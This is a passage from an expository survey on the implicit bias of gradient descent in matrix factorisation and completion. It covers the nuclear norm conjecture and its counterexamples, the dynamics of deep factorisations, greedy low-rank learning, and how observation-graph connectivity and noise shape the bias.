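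Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, used this property to prove recovery with a full-sized $U$. Let the target $X^\star$ be a $d \times d$ matrix of rank $r$ with largest eigenvalue 1 and smallest non-zero eigenvalue $1/\kappa$. Start at $U_0 = \alpha B$ with $B$ orthogonal, where $\alpha$ is at most a small multiple of $1/d$ and of $\delta\sqrt r\,\kappa$. Suppose that the property holds for rank $4r$ with $\delta$ at most a small multiple of $1/(\kappa^3\sqrt r\log^2 d)$, and that the step size $\eta$ is at most a small multiple of $\delta$. Then, up to constant factors,

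$$\|U_TU_T^\top - X^\star\|_F^2 \lesssim \frac{\alpha\sqrt d}{\kappa^2} \quad\text{for}\quad \frac{\kappa\log(d/\alpha)}{\eta} \lesssim T \lesssim \frac{1}{\eta\sqrt{d\kappa\alpha}}.$$

If we ignore the constants and set $d = 100$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\alpha = 10^{-10}$, the guarantee holds from about $28/\eta$ to $10{,}000/\eta$ steps, with a squared error of about $10^{-9}$. Unlike the conjecture, the theorem covers a finite step size and a finite initialisation, but it does not cover the limit of infinite time for a fixed $\alpha$.

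The proof follows a race between signal and error. With unlimited Gaussian measurements, the update would be

$$U_{t+1} = U_t + \eta X^\star U_t - \eta U_tU_t^\top U_t.$$

The term with $X^\star$ amplifies only the part of $U$ in the directions of the target, and the last term shrinks everything else. With finitely many measurements, the other directions can also grow, but the restricted isometry property keeps this growth slow as long as $U$ is close to low rank. For a rank-one target, the signal grows by a factor of at least $1 + \eta/3$ per step until it reaches one half, while the error stays below $9\delta$. The signal therefore reaches the target before the error becomes large.

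This depends on the factorisation, because each update of $U$ is proportional to $U$ itself. Training $X$ directly adds the measurement noise at full strength from the first step. In simulations with a rank-one target, Li, Ma and Zhang found that the factorised method recovered the target consistently, while projected gradient descent on $X$ did much worse and got worse still as $d$ rose from 100 to 150. The small start also mattered. With $\alpha = 1$ and a rank-5 target, the relative training error fell below $10^{-4}$, but the relative test error stayed around 0.1.

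The theorem needs on the order of $dr^2$ measurements, up to logarithmic factors, although order $dr$ is enough for other methods. *A High-Dimensional Statistical Theory for Convex and Nonconvex Matrix Sensing* (2025) describes the extra factor of $r$ as common throughout work on factorised gradient descent, and whether some initialisation avoids it is an open problem. Later proofs extended the result to random starts and to factorisations $UV^\top$. Chou and colleagues list recovery under restricted isometry as an open problem for products of three or more matrices.

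Under restricted isometry, the target matrix has the least nuclear norm of any matrix that fits the data, so Li, Ma and Zhang presented their theorem as a proof of the conjecture in that setting. The target also has the lowest rank, so an algorithm biased towards low rank rather than low nuclear norm would reach it too. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) points out that the theorem therefore cannot distinguish between the two biases. The same objection applies to the successful reconstructions of 2017.

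Gradient descent and nuclear norm minimisation can be told apart only on problems with too few measurements for recovery. Arora and colleagues observe that, in those cases, the 2017 plots already showed a visible gap between the gradient descent solution and the one with the least nuclear norm. Gunasekar and colleagues had also noticed gaps, and thought they might come from numerical error or a start too far from zero, or might mean the conjecture needed weakening. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) later refuted the conjecture with counterexamples.

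## Low rank instead of low norm

When too few entries of a matrix are observed to recover it, gradient descent on its factors does not find the fit with the lowest nuclear norm. Arora and colleagues compared gradient descent with nuclear norm minimisation on random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. Gradient descent produced matrices that had a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank (a continuous version of rank) and were closer to the true matrix. The effect was stronger with three factors than with two. To explain it, Arora and colleagues studied how each singular value grows during training.

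### Deep factorisation and balanced layers

A deep matrix factorisation writes the unknown matrix as a product

$$W = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1$$

and trains all the factors by gradient descent. Here $L$ is the depth, and $\ell(W)$ will denote the loss. The model is a neural network without activation functions, so its layers together compute a linear map. The layers are wide enough for $W$ to have any rank.

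Most of the theory assumes a balanced initialisation, which means that

$$W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1} = W_j W_j^\top$$

for every pair of neighbouring layers. The layers then have the same non-zero singular values, and their singular vectors line up, so each singular value of $W$ is the $L$-th power of a singular value of a single layer. Starting every layer at the same multiple of the identity satisfies the condition exactly.

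Random initialisations near zero satisfy the assumption only approximately. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved that gradient flow keeps the difference between the two sides constant, so a small mismatch stays small while the layers grow. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) states that there is no reason to expect standard networks to satisfy the assumption under practical initialisations.

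### Why large components run ahead

Suppose first that every layer is a single positive number $s$, so that the product is $\sigma = s^L$. Let $g$ be the rate at which the loss falls as $\sigma$ increases. By the chain rule, gradient flow changes each layer at the rate $\dot s = g s^{L-1}$, and therefore

$$\dot\sigma = L s^{L-1}\dot s = L g\, s^{2L-2} = L g\, \sigma^{2-2/L}.$$

Arora and colleagues proved that each singular value of a balanced matrix product obeys the same equation:

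$$\dot\sigma_r = L\,\sigma_r^{2-2/L}\,g_r, \qquad g_r = -\langle \nabla\ell(W),\, u_r v_r^\top\rangle.$$

The vectors $u_r$ and $v_r$ are the singular vectors in the decomposition $W = \sum_r \sigma_r u_r v_r^\top$, and $g_r$ measures how strongly the data push component $r$ to grow. At depth 1 the exponent is 0, so the speed depends only on $g_r$. At depth 2 the exponent is 1, so the speed is also proportional to the component's size. The exponent approaches 2 as the depth increases.

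Two components start at 0.02 and 0.01 and receive the same constant push. The table gives the size of the smaller one when the larger one reaches 1.

| Depth | Smaller component |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.065 |
| Infinite | 0.020 |

At depth 1 the initial difference of 0.01 stays the same, and at depth 2 the initial ratio of two stays the same. At greater depths the ratio grows, and smaller initial values give it more time to grow. When the components start at 0.0002 and 0.0001, the smaller one still ends at 0.5 at depth 2, but it ends at 0.006 at depth 3.

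Unequal pushes also separate the components, as they did for the depth-2 squared weights in the last section. If both components start at 0.01 and the second receives half the push, then when the first reaches 1, the second is at 0.1 for depth 2 but only 0.045 for depth 3. At depth 3 the second can never exceed 0.08, however large the first becomes. Arora and colleagues derived this limit for a loss with a single linear measurement, assuming that the singular vectors have stopped turning. Under these conditions, the ratio between the pushes is constant.

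Their experiments showed the same pattern with many measurements. When they completed a rank-5 matrix from 2,000 of its 10,000 entries, the singular values stayed near zero for a while and then rose rapidly. The change was sharper at depth 3 than at depth 2, and more singular values remained small.

### Greedy low-rank learning

The equation for $\sigma_r$ does not determine the final solution, because the pushes change as the model fits the data. Li, Luo and Lyu traced the whole process for symmetric factorisations $W = UU^\top$ and a convex loss $f(W)$. Under gradient flow on $\tfrac12 f(W)$, the factor $U$ again has velocity $-\nabla f(W)\,U$.

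Near zero, the gradient $\nabla f(W)$ is almost constant. Let $\mu_1 > \mu_2 \ge \dots$ be the eigenvalues of $-\nabla f(0)$, with $\mu_1 > 0$. If $W$ starts at size $\alpha$, its component along the $i$-th eigenvector grows like $\alpha e^{2\mu_i t}$. When the first component reaches about size 1, the second is only about $\alpha^{1-\mu_2/\mu_1}$, which tends to zero as $\alpha$ shrinks. $W$ is therefore nearly rank one when it leaves the neighbourhood of zero.

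An exact solution exists when the data reveal every entry of the target. If the target has eigenvalues $\mu_i$ and training starts at $W = \alpha I$, then

$$\sigma_i(t) = \frac{\mu_i}{1 + (\mu_i/\alpha - 1)\,e^{-2\mu_i t}}.$$

For eigenvalues 2 and 1 and $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, the first component reaches half its final size at $t = 3.6$ and the second at $t = 6.9$. At $t = 5$ they are 1.99 and 0.02, so the matrix is close to the best rank-one approximation of the target. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the two components grow at overlapping times, and at $t = 1.7$ they are 1.64 and 0.23.

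*Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) extends this result to general small initialisations. For each $k$, the matrix is close to the target's best rank-$k$ approximation for some period. *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives explicit periods like this for products of more than two matrices.

With incomplete data, Li, Luo and Lyu compare gradient flow with an algorithm that they call greedy low-rank learning:

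1. Start with $W_0 = 0$ and a matrix $U$ without columns.
2. Find the top eigenvector of $-\nabla f$ at the current matrix, and add a small multiple of it to $U$ as a new column.
3. Train all the columns of $U$ by gradient descent until they reach a stationary point.
4. Stop if no positive semidefinite matrix has a lower loss. Otherwise return to step 2.

The algorithm allows a higher rank only after training at the current rank has stalled. Li, Luo and Lyu proved that, under two conditions, gradient flow follows the algorithm's first phase as the initialisation shrinks to zero. The largest eigenvalue of $-\nabla f(0)$ must be positive and strictly larger than the second, and the starting matrix must keep a fixed share of its size along the top eigenvector as it shrinks. If $f$ is also analytic (locally equal to its Taylor series), the path stays bounded, and the first phase ends at a global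 minimum, then gradient flow ends at the same rank-one matrix as the first phase.

Later phases require further assumptions. Each stationary point must have its own eigenvalue gap and be a local minimum among matrices of the same or lower rank, and the flow must approach it with a large enough component along the next direction of growth. Li, Luo and Lyu expect these conditions to hold generically but did not prove this. They did prove that every stationary point other than a global minimum has a downhill direction, and that gradient flow from a random start has probability zero of converging to any of these points. For matrix sensing, the recovery of a low-rank matrix from linear measurements, Jin and co-workers rigorously tracked all the phases up to the target rank in 2023, according to the literature review in *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*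 (2026).

In experiments on 20-by-20 matrices of rank 3 with 30% of the entries observed, gradient descent's path approached the greedy algorithm's as the initialisation shrank. With 25% observed, the greedy algorithm recovered the target fully, but nuclear norm minimisation did not.

Greater depth keeps the unwanted components much smaller during the first phase. In the 30% problem, the two largest eigenvalues of $-\nabla f(0)$ were 6.23 and 5.41, so $1 - \mu_2/\mu_1$ is only 0.13. Ignoring constants, a start of $10^{-7}$ at depth 2 lets the second component grow to about 0.12 before the first phase ends. Li, Luo and Lyu proved under similar assumptions that, at depth 3 or more and starting from a multiple of the identity, the unwanted components stay of order $\alpha$ when a rank-one matrix solves the problem. Going deeper than 3 brings little further improvement.

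The drawback of greater depth is that training stays near zero for longer. The time needed to leave zero grows like $\log(1/\alpha)$ at depth 2 but like $\alpha^{-1/3}$ at depth 3. For $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, this is about 7 units of time at depth 2 and 100 at depth 3.

### A counterexample to the nuclear norm conjecture

The theorem about the first phase is enough to refute the 2017 conjecture. Li, Luo and Lyu constructed a completion problem that a rank-one matrix solves, but not with the least nuclear norm:

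$$\begin{pmatrix} ? & ? & 1 & R \\ ? & ? & R & ? \\ 1 & R & ? & ? \\ R & ? & ? & ? \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R > 1.$$

The top eigenvector of $-\nabla f(0)$ has the form $(a, b, a, b)$, and training in the first phase preserves this pattern. The single column of $U$ is therefore $(x, y, x, y)$, and the loss becomes

$$\tfrac12(x^2 - 1)^2 + (xy - R)^2.$$

Its only stationary points are $(0, 0)$, $(1, R)$ and $(-1, -R)$. During training the loss falls below its value at $(0, 0)$, so training must end at one of the other two. Both give the matrix $zz^\top$ with $z = (1, R, 1, R)$, which fits every observed entry and has nuclear norm $2R^2 + 2$.

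A much smaller nuclear norm is possible. In a positive semidefinite matrix, the sum of two diagonal entries is at least twice the off-diagonal entry in the row of one and the column of the other. The entries in positions $(1,4)$ and $(2,3)$ both equal $R$, so the trace, which here equals the nuclear norm, must be at least $4R$. A rank-2 matrix whose diagonal entries all equal $R$ attains this bound. For $R = 100$, the smallest possible nuclear norm is therefore 400, while gradient flow ends at a matrix with nuclear norm 20,002.

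This result holds for every positive definite starting matrix, as that matrix is scaled towards zero. The limit exists and fits the data exactly, as the conjecture requires, but it does not minimise the nuclear norm. The proof does not use the unproved assumptions about later phases.

### A problem on which every norm diverges

Razin and Cohen had already found an example that excludes all norms at once. Three entries of a 2-by-2 matrix are known and the top left one is missing:

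$$W = \begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The product of the two singular values is 1 and their difference is $|x|$, so the nuclear norm is $\sqrt{x^2 + 4}$. Every exact fit has rank 2, but some fits are much closer to rank 1 than others. Effective rank measures this closeness. Divide each singular value by their sum to obtain shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, and compute

$$\exp\left(-p_1\log p_1 - p_2\log p_2\right).$$

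The result is 2 if the singular values are equal, and it approaches 1 as one of them comes to dominate.

| Missing entry $x$ | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.099 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 70 | 70.01 and 0.014 | 70.03 | 1.002 |

A small norm requires a small $x$, and a low effective rank requires a large one.

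If $W$ starts with a positive determinant, training cannot reach an exact fit, because every exact fit has determinant $x \cdot 0 - 1 \cdot 1 = -1$ and the determinant stays positive throughout training. To change sign, the determinant would have to pass through zero, which requires a singular value to reach zero. In the equation for the singular values, the speed contains the factor $\sigma^{2-2/L}$. For $L \ge 2$ this factor shrinks at least in proportion to $\sigma$, so a positive singular value cannot reach zero in finite time. At depth 2, for example, $\sigma(t)$ is $\sigma(0)$ times an exponential.

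Now write the matrix during training as

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} x & 1 + a \\ 1 + b & c \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \ell = \tfrac12(a^2 + b^2 + c^2).$$

A positive determinant means that $xc > (1 + a)(1 + b)$. None of the three errors can exceed $\sqrt{2\ell}$ in size. Once the loss is below $\tfrac12$, the right-hand side is positive, and

$$|x| > \frac{(1 + a)(1 + b)}{|c|} \ge \frac{(1 - \sqrt{2\ell})^2}{\sqrt{2\ell}}.$$

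The missing entry must therefore exceed 5.2 at a loss of 0.01, roughly 70 at a loss of 0.0001, and 700 at a loss of 0.000001. If the loss goes to zero, $|x|$ goes to infinity.

Training reduces the bottom right entry $c$ towards its target of 0. A rank-one matrix whose off-diagonal entries are 1 must have $xc = 1$, where $x$ is the top left entry, so $c$ can shrink only if $x$ grows. Gradient flow stays close to this family of matrices, on which the loss is $1/(2x^2)$. When a depth-2 model starts from a small multiple of the identity, the off-diagonal entries eventually fall short of 1 by about $1/x^2$, and $x$ increases at the rate $2/x^2$. So $x$ grows like $(6t)^{1/3}$ and takes about 57,000 units of time to reach 70.

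Every norm of $W$ goes to infinity as $|x|$ does, because it is at least a positive constant times $|x|$ minus another constant. The argument also covers quasi-norms, which satisfy the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor. These include the Schatten-$p$ quasi-norms $(\sum_r \sigma_r^p)^{1/p}$ with $p < 1$, which approximate rank more closely than the nuclear norm does and so were a natural candidate for describing the implicit bias of deep factorisations. By contrast, Razin and Cohen bound the effective rank by 1 plus about $10\sqrt\ell$, so it falls to 1 as the loss $\ell$ goes to 0.

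These limits assume that training drives the loss to zero. Razin and Cohen proved that it does at depth 2 when the product matrix is initialized at $\alpha I$ with $0 < \alpha \le 1$. For other depths and initializations, they relied on experiments.

### How often it happens

A random starting matrix has a positive determinant with probability 0.5 if its entries are independent and have continuous distributions symmetric about zero. Changing the sign of one row changes the sign of the determinant but not the distribution of the matrix, so both signs are equally likely. The probability is also 0.5 for a product of independent random layers if the entries of at least one layer meet these conditions. Multiplying the starting matrix by a small positive number does not change the sign of its determinant, so a smaller initialisation does not prevent the divergence.

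The effect does not depend on the exact values 1, 1 and 0. If the off-diagonal entries are $z$ and $z'$, both non-zero, and the bottom right entry is $\epsilon$, the relevant starts are those whose determinant has the same sign as $zz'$. Every norm is then at least a constant times

$$\frac{|z|\,|z'|}{|\epsilon| + \sqrt{2\ell}},$$

minus another constant. For $\epsilon = 0$ this still diverges. For a small non-zero $\epsilon$ it stays finite but can be far above the minimum. The missing entry may also be in any of the four positions, with a corresponding change in the sign condition. Larger matrices behave similarly if their remaining entries extend the example with an identity block.

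Razin and Cohen tested gradient descent at depths 2, 3 and 4 from initialisations with a positive determinant, stopping each run when the loss fell below 0.0001 or after 5 million steps. The missing entry grew as the loss fell. At each depth, the runs first followed the same curve, then left it at different points, after which the entry grew less. Runs with smaller steps and smaller initialisations stayed on the curve longer. The largest improvement came from increasing the depth from 2 to 3.

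A partial explanation is that the smallest singular value can reach zero when the start is slightly unbalanced, and the determinant can then change sign. Finite steps also create such an imbalance, even after a balanced start. For an imbalance of size $\delta$, the effect is guaranteed to last for a time that grows like a power of $\log(1/\delta)$ at depth 2 and like a power of $1/\delta$ at greater depths. Real training therefore makes the missing entry large, but its growth to infinity is specific to exactly balanced gradient flow.

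### What the example refutes

If small initialisation always led to the fit with the smallest value of some norm, $x$ would stay in a bounded interval. But $x$ leaves that interval for half of all random starts, whichever norm one chooses and however small the start. So no norm can explain the bias in matrix factorisation in general, at any depth from 2 upwards. Norm minimisation may still hold on restricted classes of problems, and the nuclear norm result has been proved for one such class, commuting measurements.

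The result bears less directly on the 2017 conjecture, because the conjecture applies only if training has a limit and the limit fits the data. Here $x$ diverges, so there is no limit. In the original, symmetric version, the problem has no solution, because a positive semidefinite matrix cannot have determinant $-1$. Razin and Cohen acknowledge that their result does not formally refute the conjecture.

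Changing the last entry from 0 to 0.01 removes the divergence, but for unrestricted matrices the finite limit can still be far from the minimum nuclear norm. Fits with a non-negative determinant need $x \ge 100$ and have a nuclear norm of at least 100, while $x = 0.01$ gives a nuclear norm of only 2. But $x = 0.01$ does not give a positive semidefinite matrix. Among positive semidefinite fits, $x = 100$ has both the least nuclear norm and the lowest rank, so this example does not contradict the symmetric conjecture either. The 4-by-4 example refutes the conjecture because, even among positive semidefinite fits, minimising the nuclear norm does not minimise the rank there.

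### Does gradient descent minimise rank?

Razin and Cohen suggest that it may be more useful to interpret the implicit bias as minimising rank than as minimising a norm. They found a similar tendency in tensors, which are arrays with more than two indices. They used gradient descent to fit a sum of simple products to part of an 8-by-8-by-8 tensor of rank 1, and small initial values led to solutions of low tensor rank. In *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, Razin (2024) reports proofs of a bias towards low rank for several such factorisations, which correspond to neural networks with polynomial non-linearities.

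"Minimises rank" is too strong if taken literally. In the 2-by-2 problem, all exact fits have rank 2, so rank does not distinguish between them, yet gradient flow still approaches the set of rank-one matrices. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) notes that finding the lowest-rank matrix that agrees with the observed entries is NP-hard in general. No efficient method is therefore likely to solve every instance. Razin and Cohen describe the dynamics as a local search for low rank.

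A local search can miss the simplest solution. Take three non-negative weights, each trained as a square from the same small starting value, and the equations

$$w_1 + 0.4w_3 = 1, \qquad w_2 + 0.44w_3 = 1.1.$$

Setting $w_3 = 2.5$ and the other weights to zero satisfies both equations. At the start of training, the pushes on the three weights are 1, 1.1 and 0.884, so the second weight grows first and fits the second equation. The push on the first weight is then still 1, while the push on the third has dropped to 0.4, so the first weight grows next and training ends near $(1, 1.1, 0)$. If the weights are the diagonal entries of a matrix, this solution has rank 2, although the fit using only $w_3$ has rank 1. The rank-2 solution does have the smallest sum of weights, 2.1 compared with 2.5 for the rank-1 fit, as the theorem for commuting measurements predicts. Zhao and colleagues, citing Pesme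 and Flammarion (2023), point out that even the greedy description has exceptions for such diagonal models.

Greater depth does not remove the problem if training starts from a multiple of the identity. Arora and colleagues extended the nuclear norm theorem for commuting measurements to every depth. They also constructed measurements for which gradient flow's solution is a diagonal matrix with entries $(1, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$. Adding a small number to both off-diagonal entries of the top-left $2 \times 2$ block gives a matrix that still fits the data and has the same nuclear norm, but has a lower Schatten-$p$ quasi-norm for every $p < 1$. Gradient flow therefore stops at a matrix that is not even a local minimum of the usual smooth substitutes for rank.

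The bias towards low rank also weakens when training starts further from zero. *Limitations of Implicit Bias in Matrix Sensing* (2020) finds that gradient flow from a high-rank start does not, in general, favour the low-rank target unless that start is near zero.

Depth can be decisive when the starting weights are less symmetrical. In simulations with only the diagonal of a 20-by-20 matrix observed, *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion* (2022) found a strong bias towards low rank already at depth 3, although matrices of every rank from 1 to 20 fit the observed entries exactly. In *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, Shin and Yun (2026) explain this by coupling, meaning that fitting one observed entry affects how training fits the others. For diagonal observations, they prove that gradient flow converges to rank one if and only if its dynamics are coupled, and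 that networks of depth 3 or more are coupled unless they start out diagonal.

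## How the pattern of observed entries changes the bias

Gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm in some matrix completion problems and the rank in others. In *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024) found that much of the difference comes from the positions of the observed entries. They trained the same model each time, a product $W = AB$ of two square matrices, by gradient descent from small random weights. Depending on which entries were observed, the solution had the lowest rank, the least nuclear norm, or neither.

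### The observation graph

A pattern of observed entries can be represented as a graph with one node for each row and each column that has at least one observed entry. Row $i$ is joined to column $j$ if entry $(i,j)$ is observed. The pattern is connected if a path links every two nodes. Otherwise the graph splits into separate components. In a table of film ratings, for example, users in different components have rated no film in common. A component is complete bipartite if each of its rows is joined to each of its columns, so its observed entries form a full block of the matrix.

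Bai and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with three matrices, each of which has one more observed entry than the last:

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & ? \\ 3 & ? & ? \\ ? & ? & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & ? \\ 3 & 4 & ? \\ ? & ? & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & ? \\ 3 & 4 & ? \\ 6 & ? & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In $M_1$, the first two rows and columns form one component, and the third row and column form another. The larger component is not complete because one of its four entries is missing. $M_2$ includes that entry, so both components are complete. The 6 in $M_3$ joins the third row to the first column and makes the graph connected.

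| Matrix | Does training reach the lowest rank? | Does it reach the least nuclear norm? |
|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | No (2 instead of 1) | No (12.07 instead of 10) |
| $M_2$ | No (3 instead of 2) | Yes (10.83) |
| $M_3$ | Yes (2) | No |

$M_3$ has more than one lowest-rank completion. Filling the gaps, from top to bottom, with 0, 1 and 2 gives rank 2, and so does filling them with 0, 2 and 7. Training produces one particular rank-2 completion, but not one with the least nuclear norm.

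All the observed entries of $M_1$ and $M_2$ also appear in $M_3$, so none of them is wrong, and no adversary chose them. Adding one correct entry is enough to change the kind of simplicity that training favours.

### Why disconnected entries train separately

Let $a_i$ be row $i$ of $A$ and $b_j$ column $j$ of $B$, so that $W_{ij} = a_i \cdot b_j$. Let $r_{ij}$ be the error on entry $(i,j)$. Under gradient flow on half the sum of squared errors,

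$$\dot a_i = -\sum_j r_{ij}\,b_j, \qquad \dot b_j = -\sum_i r_{ij}\,a_i,$$

where the sums run over observed entries only. A row vector and a column vector therefore affect each other directly only if the data reveal the entry where they meet. If the graph is disconnected, the equations split into independent systems, one for each component.

Another example from Bai and colleagues has the corners and the middle observed:

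$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & ? & 3 \\ ? & 5 & ? \\ 3 & ? & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The corners form one component and the middle entry forms another. From small starting weights, training on the corners makes all their vectors multiples of a single unit vector $c$, with $a_1 = b_1 = c$ and $a_3 = b_3 = 3c$. Training on the middle entry gives $a_2 = b_2 = \sqrt5\,e$ for another unit vector $e$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $c$ and $e$, the completed matrix is

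$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \sqrt5\cos\theta & 3 \\ \sqrt5\cos\theta & 5 & 3\sqrt5\cos\theta \\ 3 & 3\sqrt5\cos\theta & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It has rank 1 only if $c$ and $e$ are parallel. But the loss contains no product of a corner vector and a middle vector, so training does not align the two directions. The random starting weights determine the angle between them, and scaling those weights down does not change it. In a large matrix, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the missing entries between components end up close to zero.

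The nuclear norm, by contrast, does not depend on the angle. The completed matrix is positive semidefinite, so its nuclear norm equals its trace, which is 15. The nuclear norm of a square matrix is never less than its trace, and every exact fit has the same diagonal entries, so 15 is the minimum nuclear norm among exact fits.

The same argument applies to $M_2$ after a change of basis that makes each fully observed block diagonal. It fails for $M_1$ because the larger component, a connected 2-by-2 problem of its own, has a missing entry. Training fills that entry with 6, which gives the block rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 7.07, whereas filling it with 1 would give a nuclear norm of 5. Training on $M_1$ therefore favours low rank within each component, but the ranks add up, and the completed matrix minimises neither rank nor nuclear norm.

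The 4-by-4 counterexample to the nuclear norm conjecture has the same structure. With separate factors $A$ and $B$, it becomes a connected 2-by-2 problem with observed entries 1, $R$ and $R$. The matrix has rank 1 when the missing entry is $R^2$, but its nuclear norm is smallest when that entry is 1.

### Moving from one rank to the next

Bai and colleagues describe the course of training with invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights that gradient flow cannot leave once inside. Any $k$ linearly independent vectors define such a manifold, consisting of all weights for which every $a_i$ and $b_j$ is a combination of those vectors. The velocity of each $a_i$ is a combination of the $b_j$, and vice versa, so all of them remain combinations of the same $k$ vectors. On this manifold, $W$ has rank at most $k$, whatever the data.

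Small starting weights lie close to the manifold with $k = 0$, which is the single point zero. In one experiment with connected data, 15 of the 16 entries of a 4-by-4 matrix were observed, and the matrix could have rank 3 only if the missing entry was 1.2. The loss fell in steps, with $W$ close to the best rank-1 fit on one plateau and the best rank-2 fit on the next, before the model reached a rank-3 fit. Smaller starting weights gave a smaller fourth singular value.

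Disconnected data create smaller invariant manifolds, on which the vectors of one component are combinations of the $k$ chosen vectors and all other vectors are zero. In the example with the corners and the middle, training first approaches a point on such a manifold, where the model fits the corners and predicts 0 for the middle entry. Some rank-one matrices fit all five entries, but training does not reach one, because the tiny middle vectors then grow in a different direction from the corner vectors and the rank rises to 2.

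Greedy low-rank learning does not describe this step correctly. Its theory assumes that the plateau is a local minimum among rank-one matrices, but here a small change that keeps the matrix rank-one lowers the loss. The greedy algorithm fills the remaining gaps with zeros, whereas gradient descent fills them with values that depend on the random initialisation.

### What the theorems cover

Bai and colleagues proved that, for every set of observed entries, each point with zero gradient either is a global minimum or has a downhill direction. The earlier theorem by Li, Luo and Lyu covered only symmetric factorisations. Bai and colleagues also proved that training leaves a plateau towards a manifold with $k$ one higher if the matrix of errors has a unique largest singular value and the plateau is a second-order stationary point within its current manifold. The second condition roughly means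 that no small move inside the manifold lowers the loss. The first condition fails, for example, when the observed entries of a 2-by-2 matrix are the two on its diagonal and both equal 2. Both components then grow together, and the rank goes straight from 0 to 2.

The nuclear norm result is also a theorem. It applies when the data are disconnected and each component is complete bipartite. If the solution approaches a limit as the starting weights shrink, and that limit fits the data, then it has the least nuclear norm of all solutions that fit the data. This extends the earlier theorem for commuting measurements, because the measurements in $M_2$ do not commute.

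No theorem shows, without further assumptions, that connected data lead to the lowest rank. Bai and colleagues prove it by assuming that training finds the best matrix at each rank along the way, which is the difficult part to prove. Their evidence comes from experiments, which cover every pattern for a 3-by-3 matrix, random patterns for 4-by-4 matrices of rank 1 to 3, and a few patterns for 10-by-10 and 20-by-20 matrices. The experiments assume that no observed entry is zero, which excludes the 2-by-2 problem on which every norm diverges.

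The claim probably has exceptions, or cases where training takes impractically long, because finding the lowest-rank completion is NP-hard in general. Some of the hard cases must be connected patterns, because the lowest rank that fits a disconnected pattern is the maximum of the lowest ranks that fit its components.

Even in easy cases, the starting weights may have to be extremely small. Bai and colleagues compared

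$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & ? \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 20 & ? \end{pmatrix},$$

where rank 1 requires 6 and 40 in the gap. For the first matrix, random starting weights with a variance of about $10^{-7}$ were small enough. For the second, they reduced the variance to as little as $10^{-83}$ to see the second singular value vanish. With 100 in place of 20, they consider it nearly impossible to reach the rank-one solution within the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic.

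### Low rank and recovery

*Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) shows that no method can recover a rank-one matrix from a disconnected pattern, because different rank-one matrices agree on all the observed entries. In the example with the corners and the middle, the product of the column $(1, p, 3)$ and the row $(1, 5/p, 3)$ fits the data for every non-zero $p$. Gradient descent therefore can't be expected to find the true matrix, but its own bias leads it to a rank-2 matrix even though infinitely many rank-one matrices fit the data.

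Disconnected patterns are unlikely in large random samples. An $n$-by-$n$ matrix needs on the order of $n\log n$ randomly placed observations to be connected with high probability, or roughly 500 for $n = 100$. Arora and colleagues used 2,000 in their experiments. Disconnection therefore matters mainly when the data are very sparse or fall into groups, such as groups of users with no films in common.

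### Noise in the target matrix

The bias could also be sensitive to small changes in the observed values. Wang and Chou (2026) studied this for fully observed matrices in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*. Their model trains on a symmetric positive semidefinite target plus a symmetric noise matrix $E$, and every layer starts at $\alpha I$. The analysis extends the noiseless results in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*.

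Noise moves each eigenvalue of the target by at most $\|E\|$, the largest singular value of $E$. With all entries observed, the eigenvalues of the product grow independently, so changing one of the target's eigenvalues changes when the corresponding component appears. Suppose the target has eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, the model has two layers and $\alpha = 0.01$. By the exact solution for gradient flow, the second component reaches half its final size at $t = 1.1$ and the third at $t = 4.6$. Between these times, the matrix is close to rank 2. If noise raises the smallest eigenvalue from 1 to 1.5, the third component reaches half its final size at $t = 3.2$, so the rank-2 phase is shorter. More noise also ended this phase earlier in Wang and Chou's experiments.

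They measure effective rank as the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value, rather than by entropy. During the phase of rank $L$, this quantity stays close to its value for the best rank-$L$ approximation of the clean target. Noise adds at most $2L\|E\|/\lambda_1$ to the bound on the difference, where $\lambda_1$ is the target's largest eigenvalue. In the example with $L = 2$ and $\|E\| = 0.5$, this noise term is 0.2, compared with a clean value of 1.5. The phase also requires small enough steps. All three plateaus were visible with a step size of 0.005 but disappeared at 0.1.

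This stability is temporary. If training continues, the model also fits the noise, and the solution includes every positive eigenvalue of the noisy target. The analysis does not cover missing entries, so it does not show whether the effect of connectivity persists when the entries are noisy.

### Deeper products and the order of the data

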